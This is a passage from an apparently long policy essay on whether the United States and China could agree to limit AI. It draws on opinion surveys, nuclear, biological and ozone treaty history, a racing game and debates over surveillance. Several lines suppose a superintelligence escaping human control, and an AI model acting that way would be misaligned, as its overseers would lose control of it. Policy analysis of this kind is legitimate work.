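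All of these trade-off questions leave out the possibility that both countries might accept the same limits. They measure how much people would sacrifice if the United States acted alone, and support for a treaty could be higher. In November 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American think tank, found that 59% of American voters supported a narrow deal with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% opposed it. A month earlier, 71% of American adults had told the institute that they disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling powerful chips to China. As in 2018, many Americans seem willing both to make an agreement with China and to hold China back.

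### Chinese opinion on AI

Fewer surveys cover China, but they show that the public likes AI and wants the state to control it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, but they also supported regulating it the most, averaging 5.6 out of 7. Their preference for government over technology firms was the strongest of the seven countries. Their preference for safety over innovation was weak enough to be due to chance.

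Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report answers from 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University in April 2024. Graduates of these universities often go on to powerful positions. About 80% of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate it. Only 17.3% thought AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 63.7% disagreed. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI out of human control came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

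Yet when Corvino and Li asked the students whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 60.7% said it would not. Only 17.3% saw a threat to humanity, so at least 43% of all the students must have thought AI unsafe without cooperation without seeing such a threat. People can evidently see a need for cooperation without being alarmed about extinction, perhaps because they are thinking of other dangers. When asked which risks of AI concerned them most, the students put surveillance and loss of privacy first.

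The question about cooperation was a little ambiguous. A student who expected AI to be dangerous whatever governments did would also have disagreed that it would be safe without cooperation. And a student could accept that safety requires cooperation without wanting China to make concessions for it.

Support for drastic measures was lower than in the United States. Among the students, 35.2% supported a six-month worldwide pause on developing large AI systems and 43.3% opposed it. An earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, found that 27.4% of its Chinese respondents supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. As in the United States, rules were much more popular than a pause, and 90.8% of respondents to the same survey wanted a framework for ethics, safety and governance to be mandatory for every large model used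 in social services.

Corvino and Li warn that students at two elite universities can't represent China, and that people under an authoritarian government may give the answers they think it wants. The answers were anonymous, but students had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid. The risk of such answers is greatest for the questions on state regulation and on cooperation with the United States, because there the majority view matched the government's position. The result on regulation is easier to believe because regulation is also popular in countries where people can speak freely. There is less evidence of this kind to support the result on cooperation.

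Lundgren and Tallberg's broader Chinese sample preferred national rules, which is a further reason for caution. The two findings are compatible, because a person may think that China and the United States have to work together and still want Beijing to write the rules that apply in China. But the difference could also come from the roughly eighteen months between the surveys, or from differences in outlook between students at top universities and everyone else.

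Public opinion probably also matters less for a treaty in China than in the United States, because Chinese leaders do not have to win competitive elections. Students' views may be some guide to those of future officials, but whether China joins an agreement in the next few years will depend mainly on what its present leaders think AI could do to China and to their own hold on power.

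## Whether past alarms over nuclear and biological weapons led to international agreements

Government leaders, not poll respondents, decide whether to sign a treaty. A few historical cases show how leaders responded when scientists and campaigners warned of a danger to all humanity. After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how to control atomic energy. They later banned biological weapons in a treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke, and both joined a successful treaty to protect the ozone layer.

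### Securitization and Sears's theory

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of the nation, or of something else of great value, so that extraordinary measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. The speaker is usually someone of high standing, and the attempt works only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. *Failed Securitization* (Ruzicka, 2019) gives an example in which the audience did not. In October 2016, British newspapers raised security concerns about a decrepit Russian fleet sailing down the English Channel, and very little followed.

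Macrosecuritization is securitization that aims to protect humanity rather than one nation. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears argued that states so often fail to act on threats to humanity because governments hear two competing stories about a dangerous technology. The first is that the technology threatens everyone and the remedy is mutual restraint, while the second is that a rival with the technology threatens the nation and the remedy is to get ahead. There is no world government to act for humanity, so joint action depends on the great powers accepting the first story. It fails when they fear each other more than the shared danger.

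Sears names three conditions that affect which story wins. The first is how stable the distribution of power is, since a government that sees a rival catching up has more reason to fear it. The second is which domestic groups influence the government and what they want. In the 1940s, for example, scientists and generals gave American leaders very different advice about the atomic bomb. The third is what leaders believe about the threat.

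### A game of racing and restraint

A hypothetical example shows how the two fears work against each other. Two states each choose either restraint or racing. The table gives their payoffs, with higher numbers being better.

| Choices | No alarm | Fear of a shared danger | Fear of a shared danger and of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other | 2 for the racer, −4 for the other |
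| Both race | 1 each | −1 each | −1 each |

Without alarm, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose both governments come to believe that the technology endangers everyone, so that each loses 2 whenever anyone races. Each then does best by matching its rival. If the rival shows restraint, restraint yields 3 and racing yields 2. If the rival races, restraint yields −2 and racing yields −1. The choice therefore depends on trust. If a government thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average, and racing is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. Restraint is better if p is above 50%.

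Fear of the rival raises this threshold. Suppose a state that holds back alone loses another 2, because the rival could use its lead to dominate it. Restraint is now worth 3p − 4(1 − p), or 7p − 4, and racing is worth the same as before, so restraint is better only if p is above 75%. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to keep its word would have held back before, but now it will race, even though the shared danger hasn't changed.

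Greater alarm about the shared danger can offset this. If that danger lowered each state's payoff by 4 instead of 2, the threshold would fall back to 50%. But both governments have to be alarmed. A government that sees no shared danger still has the payoffs in the first column and will race whatever its rival does, and an alarmed rival that knows this will race too.

In this example, trust matters however great the danger is, because one racing state is enough to cause all of the harm. If a second racer made the danger much worse, a state could have reason to hold back even when its rival raced. The model by Roussel and colleagues, described earlier, allows for this possibility.

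### Atomic energy, 1942–1946

Scientists raised the alarm about atomic weapons before any existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt of a coming arms race and urged talks with the Soviet Union. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

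After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the scientists took their warning to the public. Their main points, according to *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), were that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence against it existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation.

Americans accepted some of this message, but they were much more willing to support an agreement than to give up an American advantage. In a September 1945 poll, 90% thought the United States could not keep the secret of the bomb for long, yet about 70% did not want to share it. In October, 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% wanted the United Nations Security Council to control the production of these bombs.

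The scientists turned to the advertising industry in February 1946 to change this. *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans* (Melillo, 2023) describes the radio campaign that followed. From late summer, announcements on popular programmes such as Bob Hope's told listeners to inform themselves about atomic energy. One warned listeners that their ignorance was "a keg of dynamite" they were sitting on. The announcements urged people to read newspapers and form discussion groups, but did not explain how listeners could help bring about international control. The scientists had planned to send out a pamphlet with more information but could not raise the money. Melillo thinks the campaign was their best hope of pushing President Harry Truman to negotiate further, and that frightening people without telling them what to do backfired.

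The campaign probably came too late to matter much, because the radio announcements began after mid-1946. By then, Zaidi and Dafoe find, the American government had given up any hope it had for international control and was negotiating only for propaganda.

Alarm had a clearer effect in the first months after the war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025) recounts that in November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for a system that would remove atomic weapons from national armouries. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, pressure at home made Truman commit to international control before the secretary of state could ask Moscow for anything in return. In December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject.

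In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a radical plan, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted. The committee thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating, so it wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The United States would hand over its own bombs in stages. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan received a serious hearing partly because people feared the bomb. They also credit growing American influence, the scientists' prestige and the recent war, which had made people receptive to radical ideas.

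By then, fear of the Soviet Union was growing. In February, newspapers had reported that Soviet spies were seeking atomic secrets, and public support for cooperation fell. Even some scientists became less supportive, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate them.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and Baruch made the plan tougher. His June 1946 version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining chips, its uranium and the state of its research, before the Americans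 decided whether to continue.

The Soviet counterproposal was just as one-sided. It required all atomic bombs to be destroyed within three months, when only the United States had any, and left each country to punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Shils records in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviet Union rejected another majority report in September 1947.

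Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown foreigners so much of the Soviet Union that Stalin would have seen the inspections as a threat to its existence. In terms of the game, the measures that would have increased American trust would also have made holding back worse for the Soviet Union.

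The outcome fits Sears's theory, but it does not show what happens when leaders are thoroughly alarmed, because many American officials were not very worried about an arms race. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. Others wanted the bomb to protect Europe from the much larger Soviet army. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of these officials. Stalin seems never to have seriously considered international control.

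Some American officials also thought it was dangerous to frighten only one side. A later report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against impressing on democratic peoples "the horrors of future wars" while the populations of police states knew nothing of them. The game partly supports this worry, because an alarmed state gains nothing by restraint if its rival is not alarmed. But the chiefs' remedy was to keep their own public less informed, which made agreement even less likely.

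Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a different explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, treating them as a permanent condition rather than an emergency they could end. They find the same tendency in the climate talks of 1987–1992. If they are right, leaders can believe a warning and still do little, even when they don't much fear a rival.

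### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

A later nuclear alarm did contribute to an agreement. *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) describes how Americans gradually learned, after a series of tests in 1954, that nuclear explosions spread radioactive material around the world. Strontium 90, which can cause cancer, was found in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Federal officials played down the danger, but scientists and journalists publicised it, and activists used the fear to press for a test ban. Boyer calls these fears crucial to the treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground.

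The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the leaders, so fallout was not the only reason for the treaty. The treaty was much easier to accept than the plans of 1946. Each country could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's borders, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both could keep developing new weapons by testing underground. The treaty ended most of the fallout but did not stop the arms race, and public concern about nuclear weapons then declined.

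### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1968–1972

The ban on biological weapons best supports the view that rivals can give up a whole class of weapons. Diplomats had discussed biological and chemical weapons together for years before Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union accepted a separate ban in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. It forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, and its preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

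This language puts humanity first, as Sears's theory requires, but the United States also gave up little by accepting the ban. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons were unreliable in battle and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that poorer countries could copy the American programme. In terms of the game, holding back had become the better choice for the United States even if the Soviet Union raced, so it did not need to trust the Soviet Union to hold back too. Alarm about disease as a weapon probably made the ban more attractive, but it didn't have to overcome a strong military interest in keeping the weapons.

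The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action. According to *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2017), compromises that the great powers made to protect their own security left the convention "fundamentally flawed". The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

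*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* still considers the convention useful. Syria is the only state that has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists could not openly admit to working on them. This is some evidence that the ban created a strong norm, although states that cheat would also stay silent. NTI, an American non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, warns that the risk of such weapons is still significant.

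A treaty of this kind would be much riskier if it covered superintelligence. If one state secretly kept anthrax, the others could still deter it with nuclear weapons. A state that secretly built a superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to deter, or might lose control of the system and harm everyone.

### The early 1980s and *The Day After*

Fear of nuclear war rose again in the early 1980s, during President Ronald Reagan's first term. A campaign to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons spread across the United States. In June 1982 it helped bring as many as a million people to a demonstration in New York. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but it did not bind the president, and the superpowers never agreed to a freeze.

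In March 1983 Reagan proposed a defence against missiles, which journalists nicknamed "Star Wars", and Boyer thinks this undercut the nuclear freeze campaign. Reagan and the campaigners both appealed to the fear of nuclear war, but he proposed a new weapons programme instead of restraint. A frightening message may persuade people that something must be done without persuading them that an agreement is the right response.

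About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983, near the end of this wave. Conservatives feared, and many supporters of the freeze hoped, that it would turn the public against Reagan's defence policy. Surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in views on defence. Most Americans already supported a freeze and expected a nuclear war to be terrible, so the film had few people left to persuade. It may still have given activists an occasion to organise, which opinion surveys would not detect.

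The evidence that the film affected Reagan is stronger. He watched it on 10 October, more than a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to keep a deterrent, and that there must never be a nuclear war. The first conclusion supported the weapons buildup he had already begun.

Reagan had also said publicly in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, so the film did not give him this belief, though it may have strengthened it. A briefing he received on American war plans in autumn 1983 and reports that a NATO exercise that November had alarmed Soviet leaders may also have strengthened it. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

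Four years after the film, in December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy their land-based intermediate-range missiles and allow inspectors into each other's countries. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has denied a popular story that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the arms talks. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 explains the treaty's timing much better than the film does, because he accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. The film may have made Reagan more willing to respond, but he could not have reached an agreement alone.

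### The ozone treaty as a contrast

Governments acted faster and more effectively on the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in it over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFCs. Governments later strengthened the protocol to require a near-total phase-out, and every country joined. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

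Alarm helped, because people could easily understand a hole in the ozone layer and a higher risk of skin cancer. But negotiators had agreed on a framework for cooperation two months before the hole was reported, and scientists did not firmly establish that CFCs had caused it until about the time of the signing. Governments therefore acted before they were certain of the danger, which scientists had first predicted from theory. This is encouraging for people who want an early agreement on AI.

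The incentives, however, were very different from those of an arms race. CFCs had no military value, so the United States had nothing to fear if the Soviet Union kept using them for a few more years. DuPont, the largest producer, could sell substitutes, and it backed international limits in 1986. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. China and India joined after its members agreed on the fund. Fear of the shared danger could lead to an agreement because countries had almost no fear of a rival, and payments and trade rules dealt with most of the other reasons to refuse.

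AI has much greater military and commercial value than CFCs had, and superintelligence has no harmless substitute. Narrower AI systems could provide many of the same benefits, but not the decisive advantage that a government might hope to gain or fear a rival gaining.

### Few cases, famous cases and visible dangers

These cases are weak evidence about what alarm causes. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic talks as close to a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how leaders responded to information at each step. The order of events in 1946 is therefore informative, because support for cooperation fell after the spy reports even though the bomb was no less dangerous than before.

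The ten cases Sears examined overlap too much to count as ten separate tests. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Most also involved the same few great powers, so something particular to American or Soviet politics could explain several of the results.

The choice of cases is another problem. Ruzicka complains that scholars of securitization have mostly studied attempts that succeeded, which makes it impossible to tell whether the same words failed elsewhere. Sears avoids this mistake by studying failures too, but historians remember dangers that caused great alarm or produced a famous treaty. If officials quietly solved a global problem without any talk of survival, it would probably not appear on a list like Sears's, and alarm would seem more necessary than it is.

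The theory also risks being true by definition. Sears counts a warning as a failure if states do not respond well enough to reduce the danger. But if a historian infers that the national story won because no treaty followed, that story cannot then explain why there was no treaty. A fair test needs separate evidence of what leaders feared before they decided. Such evidence is plentiful for the United States in 1946 but, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, much scarcer for the Soviet Union.

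The most serious objection to applying these cases to AI is that people had already seen the danger of atomic bombs. Leaders in 1946 had photographs of two destroyed cities. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI's accident risks are subtler and more theoretical, and can seem "fantastic". Rendall and colleagues likewise expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Warnings about AI might therefore move leaders less than the warnings about the bomb did, and those did not produce an agreement.

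But Rendall and colleagues also point out that disbelief in superintelligence may reduce the risk of war, because a government that thinks it is a fantasy has no reason to attack a rival's data centres to stop it from being built. If leaders came to believe superintelligence was possible but saw it mainly as a weapon, the risk of war could rise before a treaty became more likely.

Visible destruction also does not always lead to an agreement, and is not always needed for one. The bombing of Hiroshima did not bring about international control of nuclear weapons, while governments agreed to limit CFCs before anyone had seen widespread harm from ozone loss. But those governments had measurements of the ozone hole, and scientists have no comparable measure of how close AI is to escaping human control.

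### The lock-in argument

Timing may matter as much as the strength of the alarm. Matthew Rendall, who co-wrote the article on the AI race, argues in a separate 2026 article that nuclear weapons became locked in before the world agreed on how dangerous they were. In 1945 leading scientists thought the bomb threatened civilisation, but Truman was only half persuaded. By the time most people accepted the danger, armies, alliances and war plans depended on the weapons, and giving them up had become very hard. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

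Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer, but far worse if they happen. That can look acceptable to each successive government, because each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves most of the danger to later ones. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, for example, a president serving four years would face a risk of about 4%, but the risk over a century would be about 63%.

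Rendall finds that the public does not consciously reason this way. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues concluded in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about. The American voters who in 2026 expected extinction from AI but did not rank AI among their top issues may feel much the same.

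The argument applies less clearly to AI. Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, whereas many researchers think the danger from superintelligence is concentrated in the period when people first build it. If they build it safely, most of the danger may be over. Rendall replies that making AI safe may be a long and messy process, more like curing all diseases than curing one, and that a solution might not last. Companies might also keep building slightly stronger systems because each step is profitable and seems unlikely to be fatal.

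The lock-in argument gives campaigners a reason to raise the alarm early, but early warnings are also the easiest to dismiss as speculation. One obstacle to an agreement on AI is greater than it was for the bomb, because businesses around the world already depend on AI, while atomic energy had no clear commercial value in the 1940s. But no country would have to give up a superintelligence if governments agreed before anyone built one. An agreement in 1946 would have required the United States to give up a weapon it already had and the Soviet Union to go without one in the meantime.

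### Rivalry as a framing and as a fact

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the national approach in his widely read essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States to reach superintelligence well ahead of China, use part of its lead to make the technology safe, and then set international rules from a position of strength. The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times.

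Critics who draw on Sears object that an essay like Aschenbrenner's helps to create the race it describes. Officials who come to believe that the nation's survival depends on being first will find it hard to slow down later, even with a comfortable lead. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme. In the game, such an essay makes holding back alone seem more dangerous, and it may also convince each side that the other will race.

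Rendall and colleagues raise more practical objections. The plan depends on China not attacking before the United States finishes, and then either accepting American terms or being forced to without unacceptable losses. It also depends on an American government using its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. They also doubt that China is racing, because they see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They note that much of the lobbying about a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from lighter regulation.

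Others reply that the rivalry is real, however people write about it. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, places AI at the centre of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. On this view, the conflict comes from the growth of Chinese power, and warmer language in Washington would not change what China can build. A government that acted as if humanity were already united could end up being the only one to show restraint. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, who are critical of the national approach, raise a similar doubt in *Existential security*, where they ask whether national security is really obsolete or people only wish it were.

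The atomic talks partly support the realists' reply. The Soviet bomb programme was under way throughout the talks, and a more generous American proposal would probably not have stopped it. But the realists' argument is weaker if it means that rivals can't agree, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaties of 1963, 1972 and 1987 while still aiming nuclear weapons at each other. Sears can also accept that rivalry is real, because the distribution of power is one of the theory's three conditions.

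A person can also accept that rivalry exists and still want an agreement. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that a policy that ignores humanity's survival defeats the central aim of national security, the nation's own survival. An American official who thinks that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill Americans and Chinese alike therefore has an ordinary national reason to seek a joint halt. The official would still need confidence that China was complying. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than AI development. They also note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it is sure it can retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which a better AI system would stop being worth having.

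## The argument that fear of AI strengthens authoritarian rule, and the replies

If the United States and China agreed to stop short of superintelligence, someone would have to check that both complied. Some critics fear whoever does the checking more than they fear the AI, because they think people who are frightened enough of extinction will accept powers that no free society should grant. They argue that governments will keep those powers after the fear has gone.

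### Three kinds of authoritarian gain

People who make this argument often treat three different outcomes as one. Existing authoritarian states could become stronger, for instance if Beijing used an AI treaty to justify watching Chinese programmers more closely. A democratic government could take emergency powers in a crisis and keep them after it ends. Or governments could create a global authority that no one could later remove.

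A reason to expect one of these outcomes is not always a reason to expect the others, because they have different causes and remedies. Courts and elections can restrain an American president but not the Chinese Communist Party. An emergency law in the United States would not create a world government, and a global authority with real inspection powers would limit Chinese leaders as well as American ones.

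All of them concern what governments can do. Fear might also change individuals' preference for obedience and strong leaders (their authoritarian attitudes) without changing any law.

### From an extreme threat to lasting powers

In winter 2025, New Humanist published one of the fullest versions of the argument about democracies. The essay starts from the idea that a large enough threat makes ordinary losses look trivial. If a measure lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves eight million of the about eight billion people alive, on average, and a lost civil liberty looks small by comparison. The essay adds that some campaigners seem to treat preventing extinction as a "sacred value", a commitment that people refuse to weigh against anything else.

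The next step in the argument is the claim that ordinary procedure is too slow. Days after the European Union approved its AI Act, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly". New Humanist objects that speed leaves little room for public debate. Britain and the United States had already set up AI safety institutes without an act of Parliament or Congress, but these could only make recommendations.

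Anyone who accepts both steps has a reason to grant exceptional powers, such as a power to shut down a company's computers without a hearing. The argument's final claim is that such powers outlast the fear that produced them. "Panics fade, but laws linger," as New Humanist puts it. The AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no firm expiry date that would force legislators to reconsider it.

The New Humanist essay does not oppose regulation. It praises the AI Act because elected representatives voted for it, it lets people file complaints, and it focuses on high-risk uses. It also warns that lobbying by technology companies could leave the rules too weak.

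The last step of the argument fits a passing panic better than it fits AI. Superintelligence would remain possible for as long as people had the chips and the knowledge to build it, so a government might keep its powers because the danger remained. Whether that was an abuse would depend on whether the danger was real, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Lind, who compares the fear of extinction to a "Covid panic", is more concerned with bad law than with tyranny. Lind thinks that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and national security, and that supporters of a comprehensive AI law and supporters of industry self-regulation both make the mistake of treating it as a single technology. Lind prefers existing law, a preference that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Joe Biden, both expressed in September 2026.

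This approach would work badly against a loss of control over AI. Existing law mostly punishes companies after they have caused harm, which would be impossible after human extinction. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments should act in advance when the harm would be too great to compensate. A general system that escaped its developers' control would also not fall within any one sector.

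Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* draws a more direct lesson from the pandemic. It argues that governments stop learning from their mistakes when they act to prevent a catastrophe, because officials can redescribe failures as necessities and justify secrecy as security. With AI, it would be hard to learn whether strict controls were needed. If ten years passed under them without a disaster, supporters could say the controls had worked and opponents could say there had never been any danger. A government could not safely settle the question by lifting the controls.

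### Thiel and the one-world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, is the best-known advocate of the argument about a global authority. He puts it in terms of the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, who he thinks could be a person, an ideology or a system of government. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, recorded in October 2024, Thiel discussed two early twentieth-century novels in which such a figure takes over the world, though neither explains convincingly how. Thiel thinks the invention of nuclear weapons supplied the answer, which is that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering to prevent it.

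Thiel says the Antichrist's slogan would be "peace and safety". He sees nothing wrong with either, but thinks people will give up far more for them when the alternative is the end of the world. A world state would have no rival to check it, and its people would have no other country to escape to. Thiel says it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI.

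The slogan "peace and safety" comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where destruction arrives suddenly while people are saying those words. Readers usually take the verse to be about complacency, so it applies at least as well to people who dismiss warnings about AI as to people who give them.

Thiel accepts that AI and nuclear weapons are dangerous and says he wants a path between catastrophe and world government. But he worries much more about world government, because almost nobody else does. Neglect may be a good reason to study a risk, but it doesn't make the risk more likely. Surveillance is also less neglected than he suggests. It was the main concern about AI among Corvino and Li's Chinese students, for example.

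In a 2025 interview quoted by the journalist Matthew d'Ancona, Thiel called "one-world governance" people's default political solution to existential risks. Surveys give little sign of this. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw more risk in AI did not tend to be more internationalist. History gives it little support either. The Hoover interview included a clip from a 1946 film with the message "one world or none", but fear of the bomb did not produce even a limited global authority, as the atomic talks showed. A world state therefore seems the least likely of the three outcomes, though it would be the hardest to reverse.

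Thiel has since applied the argument to particular people. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that in closed lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October 2026, Thiel said Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV had taken up AI because AI was unpopular. This is a charge of opportunism, and an opportunistic politician could still make entirely moderate proposals. Fortune (2026) objects that by linking AI safety researchers to the Antichrist, Thiel turns a policy disagreement into a cosmic one.

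Other critics point to Thiel's business interests. Tuddenham reports that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* accuses Thiel of warning about a world government while helping private intelligence companies expand inside existing governments. Lonsdale defends the warning in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, but he co-founded Palantir with Thiel.

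A financial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but doesn't refute it. Thiel's record is also mixed. He was an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now campaigns against building superintelligence, and he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. The charge of hypocrisy matters most for the second outcome, because a democracy that wanted to watch its citizens would need to buy the tools from a supplier.

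### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thiel's main target in the Hoover interview is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who takes catastrophic risk seriously. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

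Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people today, and the police would have to catch every one of them before they acted.

Bostrom imagines how a state might do this. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. AI software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, so it could cover everyone for less than 1% of world economic output.

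Building such a system takes years, and the danger might appear within days. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He acknowledges that somebody might activate it, and suggests designing it so that it could operate only with the consent of several independent parties. He also argues that a careful project in calm times could prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis.

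Bostrom counts the hypothesis as a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against the reasons against them, but he gives no overall verdict. He grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He later told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that it isn't clear that technological development has to continue.

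When Thiel refers to "every keystroke," he overlooks a distinction that matters for AI. Universal surveillance is Bostrom's answer to weapons that anybody could make. He places a race to build superintelligence in a different group, in which a few powerful actors have reasons to take risks that endanger everyone. Domestic surveillance is much less obviously useful in such cases, and Bostrom thinks it could make conflict between states worse. The remedy for a race is an agreement between those actors. Universal surveillance would become relevant only if superintelligence were cheap enough for small groups to build.

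Bostrom also expects people to support extreme measures mainly after they have seen a disaster. He thinks that if several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such evidence, people may never be willing to act. If he is right, seeing AI risk as speculative would hinder authoritarian rule as well as regulation. It would be hard for critics to argue that people who find the danger too far-fetched to support a licensing agency would be frightened enough to support universal surveillance. The risk of lasting emergency powers would be greatest just after a first visible disaster, when officials would be writing laws in a hurry.

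### What monitors of computing power would see

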